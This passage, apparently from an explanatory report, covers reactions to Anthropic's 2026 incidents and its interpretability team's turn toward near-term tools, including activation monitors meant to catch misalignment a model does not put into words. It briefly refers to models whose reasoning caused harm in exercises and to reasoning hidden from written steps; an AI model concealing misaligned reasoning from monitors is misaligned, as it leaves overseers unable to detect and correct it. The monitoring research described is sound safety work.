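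Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that people's views of Anthropic depend on how hard they think AI safety is. Anthropic's failures look fixable if safety mainly requires care and operational excellence, but if it requires much more, he thinks the outlook is grim for every developer. The incidents are consistent with both possibilities, since isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the harm but would not have changed how the models reasoned.

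### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that over the past year the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The incidents were one reason. The team had put considerable effort into investigating them, and such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability. Another reason was that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, so the team wants monitors that read activations directly. The team's two main practical aims are to detect misalignment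 that a model does not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

This comes a year after a similar change at Google DeepMind, but the teams' reasons differed somewhat. Nanda and colleagues stressed how little progress ambitious methods had made on the behaviours that matter, while Lindsey stresses how urgent the tools are for present systems. A tool meant for the next 6 to 18 months has to survive fewer changes in networks than a general theory does. If the tool is already running when a failure occurs, people also don't have to build it afterwards, as they had to in the summer of 2026.

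The team still does some basic research on how models think and how their training generalizes. This research describes models at several levels of abstraction, not only through their smallest parts. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that trying to shape Claude's character often changes its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Research on why this happens is the part of the new programme closest to the original hope of protecting against unforeseen failures, because such failures often occur when a known model behaves differently in a situation that nobody tested.
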